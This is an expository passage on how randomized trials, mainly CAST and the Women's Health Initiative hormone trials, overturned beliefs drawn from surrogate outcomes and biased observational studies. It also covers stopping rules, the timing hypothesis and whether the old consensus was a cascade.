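In the final count, after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died or been resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, described them all as deaths, but DeMets and Friedman show that 7 of the patients on the drugs and 1 on placebo were resuscitated. The death rate was still more than twice as high on the drugs, with 56 deaths against 25. The drugs caused about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients who took them.

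The investigators continued testing moricizine, this time with a placebo group in the first two weeks of treatment. In those weeks, 17 patients taking moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 taking placebo. The board ended the trial in 1991.

CAST became the standard warning about surrogate outcomes. The drugs had suppressed early beats in every patient who entered the randomized comparison, yet more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Early beats may predict death because a damaged heart causes both, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. Maloney described how a drug might also turn harmless early beats into a fatal rhythm, or make such a rhythm more likely when the heart is short of blood. A surrogate that predicts death is therefore a safe guide to treatment only if it also captures all of the treatment's important effects.

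### Why 3,000 patients had given no warning

Before CAST, drug companies had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. Pratt and Moye (1990) reported in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that these records gave no sign of the danger. CAST detected it with about 730 patients on the drugs.

The placebo group in CAST showed that the death rate on the two drugs was far too high for these patients. Over about 10 months, 7.7 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0 percent of those on placebo. Without the placebo figure, a doctor would have thought the drug group's rate, roughly 9 percent a year, was normal. About 8 to 15 percent of people who recover from a heart attack die in the following year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's official registry entry.

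Pratt and Moye noted that deaths from irregular rhythms were unusually rare in the placebo group, about as rare as among heart-attack survivors in earlier trials who had no irregular beats. One reason may be that the investigators had excluded patients who could not tolerate the drugs or whose heartbeat became worse on them. If so, the general death rate after a heart attack was the wrong standard for the patients who remained. Luck may also have lowered the placebo group's death rate a little, but a difference as large as the one in CAST would arise by chance in only about one in 10,000 trials of drugs that had no effect on deaths.

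Individual deaths gave doctors little reason for suspicion either. Doctors already feared sudden death in these patients, so each one looked like a failure to control the disease. The deaths were also spread over the whole 10 months, unlike the usual pattern of a rhythm disturbance caused by a drug. A pilot study had compared four drugs with placebo, but in only 500 patients. If its groups were of equal size, each had about 100 patients, and at CAST's death rates a group on one of the harmful drugs would have had about 8 deaths and the placebo group 3. Ten times as many company records would have given a more precise death rate, but still no similar untreated patients to compare it with.

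### HERS and women who already had heart disease

Nine years after CAST, *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998) reported the first large trial of hormone therapy and heart disease. The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS) enrolled 2,763 women, with an average age of 67, who already had coronary disease and still had a uterus. For an average of 4.1 years, they took either a placebo or Prempro, the combined pill that the Women's Health Initiative also tested.

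Observational studies had suggested that women like these would benefit most. In those studies, hormone users with heart disease went on to have 35 to 80 percent fewer heart attacks and similar events than non-users. In HERS, 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on placebo. The ratio was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22, so a benefit larger than 20 percent is unlikely. Hormones still improved cholesterol as expected, with LDL 11 percent lower and HDL, the protective kind, 10 percent higher than in the placebo group. Thirty-four women on hormones developed blood clots in their veins, compared with 12 on placebo.

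The difference between the groups changed over time. Heart events were 52 percent more common on hormones in the first year and 33 percent less common in the fourth and fifth years. So strong a trend would seldom arise by chance, but Hulley and colleagues warned that the later comparisons were no longer truly randomized. If hormones cause the most vulnerable women to have heart attacks early, the women left in the hormone group will be healthier than those left in the placebo group. Hulley's team advised women with heart disease not to start hormones, but thought that those already taking them could reasonably continue. *Hormone Replacement* (1998), a commentary for doctors published that November, also took the late improvement seriously and suggested that improved cholesterol levels might explain it. Follow-up to 6.8 years found no overall effect on the women's risk of heart events.

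HERS was a stronger study than its size suggests. The precision of such a trial depends mainly on how many events occur, and women with heart disease, like those in HERS, have many more heart attacks than healthy women. HERS recorded 348 heart events, while the first report of the Women's Health Initiative's combined-therapy trial, which had six times as many women, recorded 286. HERS therefore measured the effect on heart disease slightly more precisely.

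How much HERS should have changed a doctor's mind depends on how much shared bias the doctor allowed for in the observational studies. In the earlier illustration, those studies gave a risk ratio of 0.60. Adding HERS moves the estimate to 0.94 for a doctor who allowed for a typical shared bias of 0.3, which removes most of the expected benefit, but only to 0.66 for a doctor who allowed for none. Both figures assume that hormones affect the hearts of healthy women and women with heart disease in the same way, which doctors had some reason to doubt. After HERS, the American Heart Association recommended against starting hormones to protect women who had heart disease, but it made no firm recommendation for healthy women while it waited for trials such as the Women's Health Initiative. That caution is understandable if the belief about healthy women rested on real evidence. If the belief came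 from a cascade with no more evidence behind it than a few doctors' opinions, HERS should have been enough to end it, even if doctors gave the trial much less weight because its patients were different.

### The combined-therapy trial

Rossouw, Anderson, Prentice and colleagues (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, addressed the question that HERS had left open. Staff at 40 centres recruited most participants by mailing invitations to women of the right age. They assigned 8,506 women to the combined hormone pill and 8,102 to placebo. The women's average age was 63, with a third in their fifties, 45 percent in their sixties and the rest in their seventies. Only 7.7 percent reported cardiovascular disease, and about three quarters had never used hormones.

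The main outcome was coronary heart disease, meaning a heart attack or death from blocked heart arteries. The researchers named breast cancer in advance as the main harm to watch for. They also created a global index, which counted each woman's first serious event from a list of major diseases, or her death from another cause. The doctors who classified the outcomes did not know which women were taking hormones.

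The table gives the results after an average of 5.2 years. Rates are cases per 10,000 women a year.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Difference | Hazard ratio | Nominal 95% interval | Adjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 | 0.85–1.97 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 | 1.41 | 1.07–1.85 | 0.86–2.31 |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 16 | 8 | +8 | 2.13 | 1.39–3.25 | 0.99–4.56 |
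| All clots in the veins or lungs | 34 | 16 | +18 | 2.11 | 1.58–2.82 | 1.26–3.55 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 | 1.26 | 1.00–1.59 | 0.83–1.92 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.92 | 0.32–1.24 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.98 | 0.33–1.33 |
| Global index | 170 | 151 | +19 | 1.15 | 1.03–1.28 | 0.95–1.39 |

Over the whole trial, about one more woman in every 100 on hormones than on placebo had an event in the global index. Death rates were almost identical, at 52 and 53 per 10,000 a year. In the first year, 43 women on hormones had coronary heart disease, compared with 23 on placebo, while breast cancer became more common in the hormone group only after several years.

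Many women did not take the pills as planned, which probably made the effects look smaller. In the hormone group, 42 percent stopped at some point, and in the placebo group 10.7 percent began taking hormones prescribed by their own doctors. When the researchers stopped counting events six months after a woman stopped taking her pills, the hazard ratio rose to 1.51 for heart disease and 1.49 for breast cancer. But women who keep taking pills may differ from those who stop, so random assignment does not fully protect these figures from bias. Blinding was also incomplete, because clinic gynecologists learned the treatment of 3,444 women on hormones and 548 on placebo, mostly to manage bleeding. These gynecologists took no part in judging outcomes.

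### The stopping rule and the two kinds of interval

The more often a safety board checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to see an alarming difference that is due to chance. Boards therefore usually require stronger evidence to stop a trial early than they would from a single check, as DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) explain. If a board used the usual 5 percent threshold at each of five checks, the risk of a false alarm would be about 14 percent. Monitoring several diseases raises the risk further. With eight independent outcomes, even a single check has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

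The planners of the Women's Health Initiative therefore set limits in advance for stopping the trial. The limits were very strict at the early checks, when a few cases can change the result, and became looser as data accumulated. The planners required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. For seven of the outcomes, they made the limit for harm stricter to allow for the number of diseases they were watching. They did not do this for breast cancer because they had already singled it out as the main expected harm. They used the global index to check whether the overall balance also pointed to harm.

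At the tenth check, in May 2002, the result for breast cancer was 3.19 standard errors from no difference, beyond the limit of 2.32. The global index also pointed towards harm. The excess of heart disease had persisted but stayed within its stricter limit. The board stopped the trial, which was testing for protection against heart disease, because of the breast cancer result.

The result of 3.19 standard errors and the nominal interval that begins at 1.00 seem inconsistent because they come from different calculations. The board used a weighted test, which counts some cases more than others, while the hazard ratio summarizes the whole trial in one figure. Breast cancer developed in 37 women on hormones and 47 on placebo during the first two years, and in 34 and 12 during the fifth. With this pattern, a test that gives more weight to later cases gives stronger evidence of harm.

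A nominal interval is the ordinary kind, suitable for a trial that checks one outcome once. The adjusted intervals allow for repeated checks and, for most diseases, for the number of outcomes as well. Of the adjusted intervals in the table, only the one for all clots excludes 1. Rossouw and colleagues relied mainly on the nominal intervals, citing other studies, the known biology of the hormones and the agreement between related outcomes. Their argument is strong for clots, because HERS had also found an increase, and for breast cancer, because earlier observational studies had linked it to combined therapy. It is weaker for heart disease, because HERS had found no overall increase.

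The choice of interval matters much less for the belief that hormones prevent heart disease, which had led so many healthy women to take them. Even the adjusted interval excludes a reduction in heart disease of more than 15 percent, whereas observational studies had suggested a reduction of 40 to 50 percent. A doctor could therefore conclude that the combined pill did not provide the promised protection while remaining unsure whether it caused heart attacks.

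Stopping the trial early probably did not hide a benefit that would have appeared later. Rossouw and colleagues calculated that, even if hormones had cut heart disease by 55 percent for the rest of the planned period, the trial would have had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a benefit overall.

### Estrogen alone

The separate trial of estrogen alone continued until 2004. *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee, 2004) reported on 10,739 women whose uterus had been removed. They took either Premarin or a placebo. Their average age was 64, and average follow-up was 6.8 years.

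This trial ended with much less agreement. The safety board reviewed the data twice in late 2003 and early 2004 without reaching a consensus, and no result had crossed its limit for stopping the trial. The NIH still decided to stop it in February 2004. Estrogen appeared to have no effect on heart disease and raised the risk of stroke, and officials thought it unacceptable to expose healthy women to that risk when the remaining year was unlikely to reveal a benefit. When the analysis included data that came in before participants heard about the decision, the stroke result just crossed its limit.

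| Outcome | Estrogen | Placebo | Difference | Hazard ratio | Nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 49 | 54 | −5 | 0.91 | 0.75–1.12 |
| Stroke | 44 | 32 | +12 | 1.39 | 1.10–1.77 |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 13 | 10 | +3 | 1.34 | 0.87–2.06 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 26 | 33 | −7 | 0.77 | 0.59–1.01 |
| Colorectal cancer | 17 | 16 | +1 | 1.08 | 0.75–1.55 |
| Hip fracture | 11 | 17 | −6 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.91 |
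| Global index | 192 | 190 | +2 | 1.01 | 0.91–1.12 |

Both treatments raised the risk of stroke by about 40 percent and lowered the risk of hip fracture by more than a third. They differed most on breast cancer, which was 26 percent more common with the combined pill and 23 percent less common with estrogen alone. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The progestin is an obvious possible cause, but the trials do not prove it. The women in the estrogen trial had all undergone a hysterectomy, were heavier on average, and were nearly twice as likely to have used hormones before as those in the combined-pill trial. The Steering Committee warned that such differences could make a simple comparison misleading.

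Neither trial found the expected protection against heart disease. The committee judged that its data ruled out a reduction in heart disease of more than 25 percent. Yet estrogen lowered LDL by 13.7 percent in a year, compared with 1.0 percent on placebo, and raised HDL by 15.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent. It also raised blood pressure slightly and increased triglycerides, another fat in the blood. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, doctors could learn too little about the treatment's other effects from a favourable change in one measure.

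### Why doctors had reason to believe the results

CAST and the Women's Health Initiative assigned treatment at random, which made the treatment and placebo groups comparable in a way that patient records could not, however many there were. Both trials also measured outcomes that patients cared about, such as death and heart attacks. Doctors could not dismiss these as technicalities, as they could a change in cholesterol or in a heart tracing.

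A trial did not always have to be very large to overturn a practice. CAST compared encainide and flecainide with placebo in only 1,498 patients, with 89 deaths or cardiac arrests, and it was convincing because the difference between the groups was so large. The Women's Health Initiative needed thousands of participants to detect modest effects on uncommon events, and its size made it possible to study the women who were taking hormones for prevention.

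HERS had random assignment, important outcomes and plenty of heart events, yet it had limited influence on advice for healthy women. This was probably because its participants were ill, and because it found no overall effect on heart disease but hints of a later benefit, which left room for hope that the treatment worked. The combined-therapy trial, by contrast, found several harms in generally healthy women. CAST had also studied the kind of patient to whom many doctors were giving the drugs.

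Public money paid for both CAST and the Women's Health Initiative, although the manufacturer, Wyeth-Ayerst, donated the pills and placebos for the combined-therapy trial. Wyeth-Ayerst also paid for HERS, which cost $40 million according to *The Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study (HERS)* (1998), and one of the company's employees was an author. A company's interest in selling a drug can make a favourable result less credible, but the HERS result was unfavourable to Wyeth-Ayerst's product. Public funding may have had more effect on how the news spread. In 1989 the government told the press about CAST before it had published any data, and Maloney complained that doctors had to advise frightened patients while knowing no more than the patients did. The journal article did not appear until August, so doctors who stopped prescribing the drugs in April were trusting the institute and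 its safety board.

DeMets and Friedman point out that if a safety board stops a trial too soon, doctors may not be convinced by the result, and more patients will take a harmful drug. Waiting too long exposes the trial's own participants to that harm. HERS shows the danger of stopping too soon. After a year, its board saw 1.8 times as much heart disease among participants taking hormones, but the difference disappeared over the full trial.

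### What the trials left open

CAST tested three drugs in heart-attack survivors with mild rhythm disturbances. It did not test other drugs of the same kind, and it excluded people with the immediately life-threatening rhythms for which regulators continued to allow encainide and flecainide. *Cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (1992), a review of the findings, cautioned against extending them to rhythm disturbances that begin in the upper part of the heart or are not caused by poor blood supply.

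The Women's Health Initiative tested one dose of one combined pill and one dose of one estrogen. Rossouw and colleagues acknowledged that lower doses, other hormones or skin patches might have different effects. The trials were not designed to study relief of hot flashes, and in the estrogen trial the researchers excluded some women with symptoms because the women's own doctors thought they should stay on hormones.

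Age was the most important open question. Participants were 63 on average, about 12 years past the usual age of menopause, while women who want relief from hot flashes are usually younger. But a trial of younger women alone would have needed far more participants or many more years, because they develop heart disease less often. In the estrogen trial's placebo group, 24 of every 10,000 women in their fifties developed it each year, compared with 84 of every 10,000 in their seventies. Including older women also suited the question of long-term prevention, since many women taking hormones in the 1990s were over 60.

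The drawback was weak evidence about younger women. Rossouw and colleagues found no notable difference by age in the combined pill's effect on heart disease, but only a third of their participants were under 60, and heart disease is least common at that age. In the estrogen trial, 16 women in their fifties developed heart disease on estrogen and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.56. The ratio for women in their seventies was 1.04. Differences between age groups at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The confidence interval for women in their fifties was 0.30 to 1.03, so the results were compatible with either a large benefit for younger women or none.

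## Why earlier observational studies agreed with each other but not with the trial

In observational studies, women who took hormones had 40 to 50 percent less heart disease, but two large randomized trials in mostly healthy women found no such protection. Some of the gap could come from which women choose hormones, and some from how researchers counted heart attacks soon after treatment began. Hormones might also work differently in women who start them near menopause, as most users do but most trial participants did not.

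### What the nurses' records showed

Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 when 121,700 American nurses filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. They answered another every two years. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Stampfer, Colditz and colleagues, 1991) reported on 48,470 of them, followed after menopause for up to ten years. Those taking estrogen had a relative risk of 0.56 for a heart attack or death from coronary disease (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80).

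*A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths among 70,533 nurses. Adjusted only for age, the relative risk for women taking hormones was 0.54. Adjusting for weight, smoking and similar factors raised it to 0.61, and adding diet, exercise, vitamins and aspirin raised it to 0.64. On the logarithmic scale, these further adjustments removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. The rest could be real or could come from differences that the questionnaires missed.

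Stampfer and Colditz also wrote *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease*, so its pooled estimate of 0.56 was not independent confirmation. The results it covered also varied more than that figure suggests. Five studies comparing hospital patients with and without heart disease mostly found no effect, although Stampfer and Colditz thought suitable comparison patients were hard to find for such studies. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town, found a higher risk among estrogen users. A reanalysis of its data hinted at protection in younger women and harm in older ones, but neither result was statistically significant.

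To check for bias, the Nurses' Health Study investigators repeated their analysis in 1991 among nurses who had recently seen a doctor, and the relative risk was 0.45. Among nurses who did not smoke and had no diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or obesity, it was 0.53. If the benefit had come from users' better health or medical care, it should have shrunk in these more uniform groups. In 2000 Grodstein and colleagues added that all nurses know about health care and can get it, and concluded that differences in lifestyle probably did not explain their results.

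Even this favourable study gave little reason to expect much cardiovascular benefit from the combined pill. Nurses taking estrogen with a progestin had 36 percent less coronary disease than those who had never used hormones, but 45 percent more strokes. For coronary disease and stroke combined, the relative risk was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.11.

### Healthier women chose hormones

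A drug that does nothing can appear to protect the heart if healthier women are more likely to take it. Suppose that 2 percent of healthier women and 6 percent of less healthy women have a heart attack over ten years. If 800 of 1,000 users but only 400 of 1,000 non-users belong to the healthier group, the users will have 28 heart attacks and the non-users will have 44. The relative risk is 0.64, so the drug seems to prevent more than a third of heart attacks.

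Women who took hormones already differed from other women before they started. CMAJ reported in 1999 on a Swedish study that followed 1,201 women for 24 years. The 15 percent who eventually used hormones had started out with lower blood pressure, less obesity, more exercise and higher social status than the others.

Posthuma, Westendorp and Vandenbroucke (1994), in *Cardioprotective effect of hormone replacement therapy in postmenopausal women*, looked for signs that women who took hormones were already healthier than those who didn't. They went back to the studies behind three pooled analyses and checked how many women developed cancer of any kind. Nobody expected estrogen to prevent cancer in general, so a lower rate among users would suggest such a difference. Users did tend to have less cancer, and the researchers warned that the benefit to the heart might be partly an illusion.

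Social class may have been the most important difference. Reviewers who searched the literature up to December 2000 separated the studies that had adjusted for it from those that had not. The published summary of their work is titled *observational studies adjusting for socioeconomic status and lifestyle show no association*. All these studies appeared before the trial ended, so anyone who sorted them this way could have seen the problem before July 2002. But social class is a weaker explanation for the nurses, who all had the same occupation.

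Women who keep taking a drug also differ from women who stop. Suppose 1,000 women start another useless drug. The 600 who continue also take their blood-pressure pills and go to check-ups. Of these women, 3 percent have a heart attack, compared with 6 percent of the 400 who stop. The heart attack rate for the whole group is 4.2 percent, but a researcher who looks only at continuing users sees 3 percent. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, found a larger difference with a placebo. About 15 percent of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who took fewer.

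### The same clinics, two kinds of study

The Women's Health Initiative made it possible to measure the bias directly, because it followed 93,676 women in an observational study alongside its trials. The same 40 clinics recruited both groups over nearly the same years and used many of the same questionnaires, so differences in place, period or record-keeping could explain little of any disagreement between the observational and trial results.

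The disagreement was still large. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) found that the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and clots with combined therapy were 39 to 48 percent lower than the trial's after adjustment for age. *Combined Analysis of Women's Health Initiative Observational and Clinical Trial Data* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2006) made the same comparison for estrogen alone. The last column of the table divides the observational hazard ratio by the trial's after further adjustment for weight, education, smoking, age at menopause and physical functioning, so a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

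| Outcome | Observational study | Trial | Observational ÷ trial, after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.77 (0.59–0.99) |
| Stroke | 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.74 (0.55–0.99) |
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.63 (0.44–0.92) |

Estrogen users were better off than non-users in nearly every respect the researchers recorded. After adjustment for age, 3.5 percent of users had diabetes, compared with 7.6 percent of non-users, and 23 percent were obese, compared with 35 percent. But adjusting for such differences closed only a small part of the gap. For heart disease, the remaining factor of 0.77 corresponds to a bias of about 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, close to the shared bias of 0.3 that made one trial outweigh sixteen studies in the earlier illustration.

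The trials showed that hormones cause clots, but estrogen users in the observational study had fewer clots than non-users. This should have worried anyone who trusted comparisons between users and non-users. The women in the observational study reported their own clots, which makes those figures somewhat less reliable, but memory errors are unlikely to turn a one-third increase into a decrease of more than a fifth.

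### Heart attacks soon after starting

The two kinds of study also followed women at different stages of treatment. In the observational study, 80 percent of users had taken estrogen for at least five years and 42 percent for at least fifteen. Only 6.5 percent had taken it for less than two years. The trials followed women from their first day on the assigned pills, so they could detect early harm that the observational study largely missed.

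A drug that causes heart attacks can look protective if a study misses the early ones. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women start hormones and another 1,000 do not, and 100 women in each group have vulnerable arteries. In the first year, 30 users and 10 non-users have heart attacks, all of them among the vulnerable women. A researcher then recruits everyone who has not had a heart attack, including 70 vulnerable users and 90 vulnerable non-users. From then on the drug has no effect, and half of the remaining vulnerable women in each group have heart attacks. The researcher counts 35 heart attacks among 970 users and 45 among 990 non-users, a relative risk of 0.79. Including the first year, users have 65 heart attacks and non-users have 55.

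This error is probably too small to explain the old results alone. In the combined-therapy trial, the hormone group had about 20 more cases of heart disease than the placebo group in the first year. At the placebo group's rate, a group of that size would have about 128 cases over five years. Even if all 20 women would otherwise have been among those 128, leaving them out would lower the count only to 108, a ratio of 0.84.

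The Nurses' Health Study could make the problem worse, because it recorded hormone use only every two years. Suppose a nurse reported no use in June 1984, started hormones in January 1985 and had a heart attack in August. The researchers would have counted her heart attack among non-users, making hormones look safer. In 2000, Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of treatment.

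The relative risk of heart attack was 0.40 among nurses who had used hormones for less than a year and 0.74 among those who had used them for ten years or more. If hormones slowly protected the arteries, the benefit should have grown with longer use. The decline makes more sense if women tend to start hormones when they are in good health and this advantage fades over time. However, the figure for the first year is based on only nine heart attacks.

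Prentice and colleagues compared women who had been on hormones for the same length of time and adjusted for other differences. The trial and the observational study then gave similar results for heart disease, with both combined therapy and estrogen alone. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, a guide to studying the effects of drugs, uses hormone therapy as its example of why researchers should follow people from the start of treatment.

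### The nurses' records analysed as a trial

The most direct test was *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008), which treated the Nurses' Health Study as a series of trials. Among the women who would have been eligible for each trial, it compared those who had just started combined therapy with those who had not. It kept each woman in her original group whatever she did later, as researchers do in a real trial. Grodstein, Manson and Willett, who had worked on the original analyses, were co-authors.

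| Group or period | Hazard ratio by original group (95% interval) | Hazard ratio adjusted for switching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Later after menopause | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The large overall benefit disappeared. Many women started or stopped hormones after joining a group, which by itself would push the hazard ratio towards 1. The estimates in the last column correct for this by giving extra weight to women who kept to their original choice, so that they stand in for similar women who switched. The overall result hardly changes, so switching does not explain why the large benefit disappeared.

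Most of the change in results came from asking what happened to women after they started hormones, instead of comparing current users with women who had never used them. Nobody had collected better information about the nurses' incomes or habits. The earlier checks had failed because limiting the analysis to nurses who saw doctors regularly made users and non-users more alike, but still left out the heart attacks that women had soon after starting hormones.

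The nurses' results agree closely with the trial's in the first two years but less closely over the whole period. The nurses' overall ratio of 0.96 is about 1.8 standard errors below the trial's first published figure of 1.29. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference to the nurses' longer follow-up and to how recently many of them had gone through menopause.

### Whether it matters when women start

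That second reason leads to the timing hypothesis, which holds that hormones protect the heart if women start them soon after menopause but not if they start much later. One proposed mechanism is that estrogen slows the build-up of fatty deposits in healthy arteries but makes existing deposits more likely to rupture. If so, the observational studies may have been partly right about the women they followed, and the trials right about theirs. The cardiologist Hodis made this case in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008*, arguing that the trials had shown potential harm mainly in women who started after age 60 or more than ten years after menopause.

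In the nurses' reanalysis, women who started early did better than those who started late, and younger women did better than older women in the estrogen trial and the old Framingham data. These results are consistent with an effect of timing. But the hazard ratio of 0.54 for nurses who started early has a confidence interval of 0.19 to 1.51, which allows for anything from a very large benefit to substantial harm. The difference between early and late starters is better supported than the benefit to early starters. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time in the simpler analysis and 1 percent in the adjusted one.

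Two randomized trials tested the hypothesis by measuring arteries. In KEEPS, the Kronos Early Estrogen Prevention Study, 727 women within three years of menopause took one of two forms of estrogen with progesterone, or a placebo. After four years, ultrasound scans showed that their neck artery walls had thickened at about the same rate in all three groups.

Hodis led the Early versus Late Intervention Trial with Estradiol (ELITE), which enrolled 643 women who were either less than six years or at least ten years past menopause. Over about five years, the carotid artery wall in the first group thickened by 0.0044 millimetres a year on estrogen, compared with 0.0078 on placebo. Estrogen had no clear effect on thickening in the second group. Scans of the heart's arteries showed no difference between estrogen and placebo in either group.

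Artery thickness is a surrogate outcome, and hormones had already improved cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. ELITE therefore supports the idea that timing changes the effect on arteries, but not the claim that early treatment prevents heart disease. To settle whether it does, researchers would need to follow about 24,000 women in their fifties for five years. They would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in heart disease, assuming the same rate of disease as among women of that age in the estrogen trial's placebo group.

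Timing also doesn't explain why estrogen users in the observational study had fewer blood clots, or why the apparent benefit to the nurses was greatest in their first year of use. Whatever effect hormones have on women who start early, some of the benefit in the original estimates came from the study method.

### Was the old consensus a cascade?

The researchers who built the case for hormones were wrong because their studies shared a bias that their checks could not detect. They based their belief in the benefit on data they had read, and in many cases collected, rather than on their colleagues' opinions. They worked with separate groups of women, published their methods and looked for errors. Deborah Grady, who led the review behind the American College of Physicians' 1992 guideline, later helped to run HERS, the first trial to contradict the belief.

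The American College of Physicians and the Preventive Services Task Force based their official guidelines on largely the same studies, so a flaw in those studies could mislead both panels. Together, the two guidelines therefore gave the practice less support than they would have if each panel had relied on different studies.

Ordinary doctors were further from the evidence. California Healthline's *Hormone Replacement* reported that women in the South and women with college degrees were the most likely to take hormones. Nancy Keating, the Boston researcher who led the underlying study, said she would not expect so much variation if people were deciding based on risks and benefits. Doctors imitating their local colleagues could explain the variation, but so could differences in what patients asked for. *Impact of postmenopausal hormone therapy on cardiovascular events and cancer* (1997) attributed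 prescribing at the time to marketing and to individual interpretations of inadequate evidence.

Marketing could look like independent expert opinion. Court documents described in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* show that Wyeth, the maker of Prempro, paid for ghostwritten articles in medical journals. Some of the articles defended the supposed benefits to the heart. Suppose a doctor reads five favourable reviews and treats each as an independent opinion that is right 70 percent of the time. Together they seem to provide odds of about 69 to 1 in the treatment's favour. If a company arranged all five and would have done so whatever the truth, they provide no evidence. PLoS Medicine's *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) quotes Adriane Fugh-Berman, who studied the documents, as concluding that such articles "almost certainly contributed" to widespread use. The documents are good evidence of what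 Wyeth tried to do, but not of how many prescriptions resulted.

Doubts were public throughout, including in the Framingham report and the Dutch warning about cancer rates. In *Does Estrogen Therapy Have a Role in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, Newnham and Silberberg (1999) told American family doctors that the possible benefits "have been greatly overstated" and that preventing heart disease was not yet a reason to prescribe hormones. The government had already begun the Women's Health Initiative because it considered the question open.

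The 1997 paper also pooled 22 small trials that had tested hormones for other purposes and whose reports mentioned heart problems only in passing. The odds ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.39, with an interval from 0.48 to 3.95. That result is about 3.5 times as probable if hormones have no effect as if they cut the risk by 44 percent. In the simple cascade described earlier, the evidence behind everyone's choice amounts to odds of only 5.4 to 1. Even the modest contrary evidence from the pooled trials would reduce this to about 1.6 to 1, low enough for doctors with private doubts to stop following the others.

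HERS was far stronger evidence, but only if its results applied to women without heart disease. A doctor who thought there was an even chance that they did could treat HERS as roughly doubling the odds against a benefit. HERS and the 22 small trials together would have moved the cascade's odds from 5.4 to 1 in favour of hormones to about 1.3 to 1 against. Yet prescriptions were far higher in 1999, the year after HERS, than in 1995.

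Few doctors may have read the 1997 paper, and a cascade can continue when people don't see the evidence against it. Marketing, habit and relief of hot flashes could also have kept prescriptions high. Still, a belief that rested on two or three doctors' opinions should not have survived so much public criticism and a large trial that contradicted it. The consensus was mainly a reasonable inference from biased evidence. Researchers drew that inference for themselves, and most other doctors accepted it on trust. The consensus most resembled a cascade in how sure people were, because many doctors who prescribed hormones were more confident of the benefit than the panels that had reviewed the studies.

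## How fast prescribing fell, and for whom

Prescribing records can help show whether doctors had followed the evidence on hormone therapy or copied one another. If they had followed the evidence, they should have cut back somewhat after HERS in 1998 and much more after the Women's Health Initiative reported in 2002, mainly on the combined pill. If they had copied one another in a cascade, HERS alone should have ended the practice, and doubt could have spread to related treatments. But the records show only what women took, not why they took it or stopped.

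### A small response to HERS and a large one in 2002

The most direct comparison of the two trials comes from San Francisco, where women aged 50 to 74 reported their hormone use when they had mammograms. In 1997 about 41 percent were taking hormones, and use was growing by 1 percent a quarter. After HERS it fell by 1 percent a quarter, and after July 2002 by 18 percent a quarter. The data cover almost 152,000 mammograms, so chance cannot explain the second decline. The first decline is less certain because its confidence interval runs from 0 to 3 percent. Women who go for mammograms may follow medical advice more closely than other women.

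If use had kept growing at 1 percent a quarter, it would have risen 17 percent over the roughly 16 quarters between the two trials. At the rate of decline after HERS, it would have fallen 15 percent. HERS may therefore have left use about 25 percent below its earlier path, although growth would probably have slowed at some point anyway.

Other records show a similar pause. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, which used retail pharmacy data, reports that US prescriptions stopped growing after 1999 and stayed level until June 2002. Among non-Hispanic white women in Marin County, California, use of combined therapy held steady from 1995 to 1998, fell by 14 percent between 1998 and 2001, and fell by 57 percent between 2002 and 2006–07, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*.

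This pattern counts against a simple cascade. It fits better with doctors who took HERS seriously but doubted that it applied to healthy women.

Even so, it is surprising that most of the fall in use came after the 2002 trial. In the earlier illustration with a shared bias of 0.3, HERS moves the estimated risk ratio from 0.60 to 0.94, and adding the 2002 trial moves it only to 1.07. A doctor who applied both trials fully to healthy women would therefore have changed their mind about heart disease mostly in 1998.

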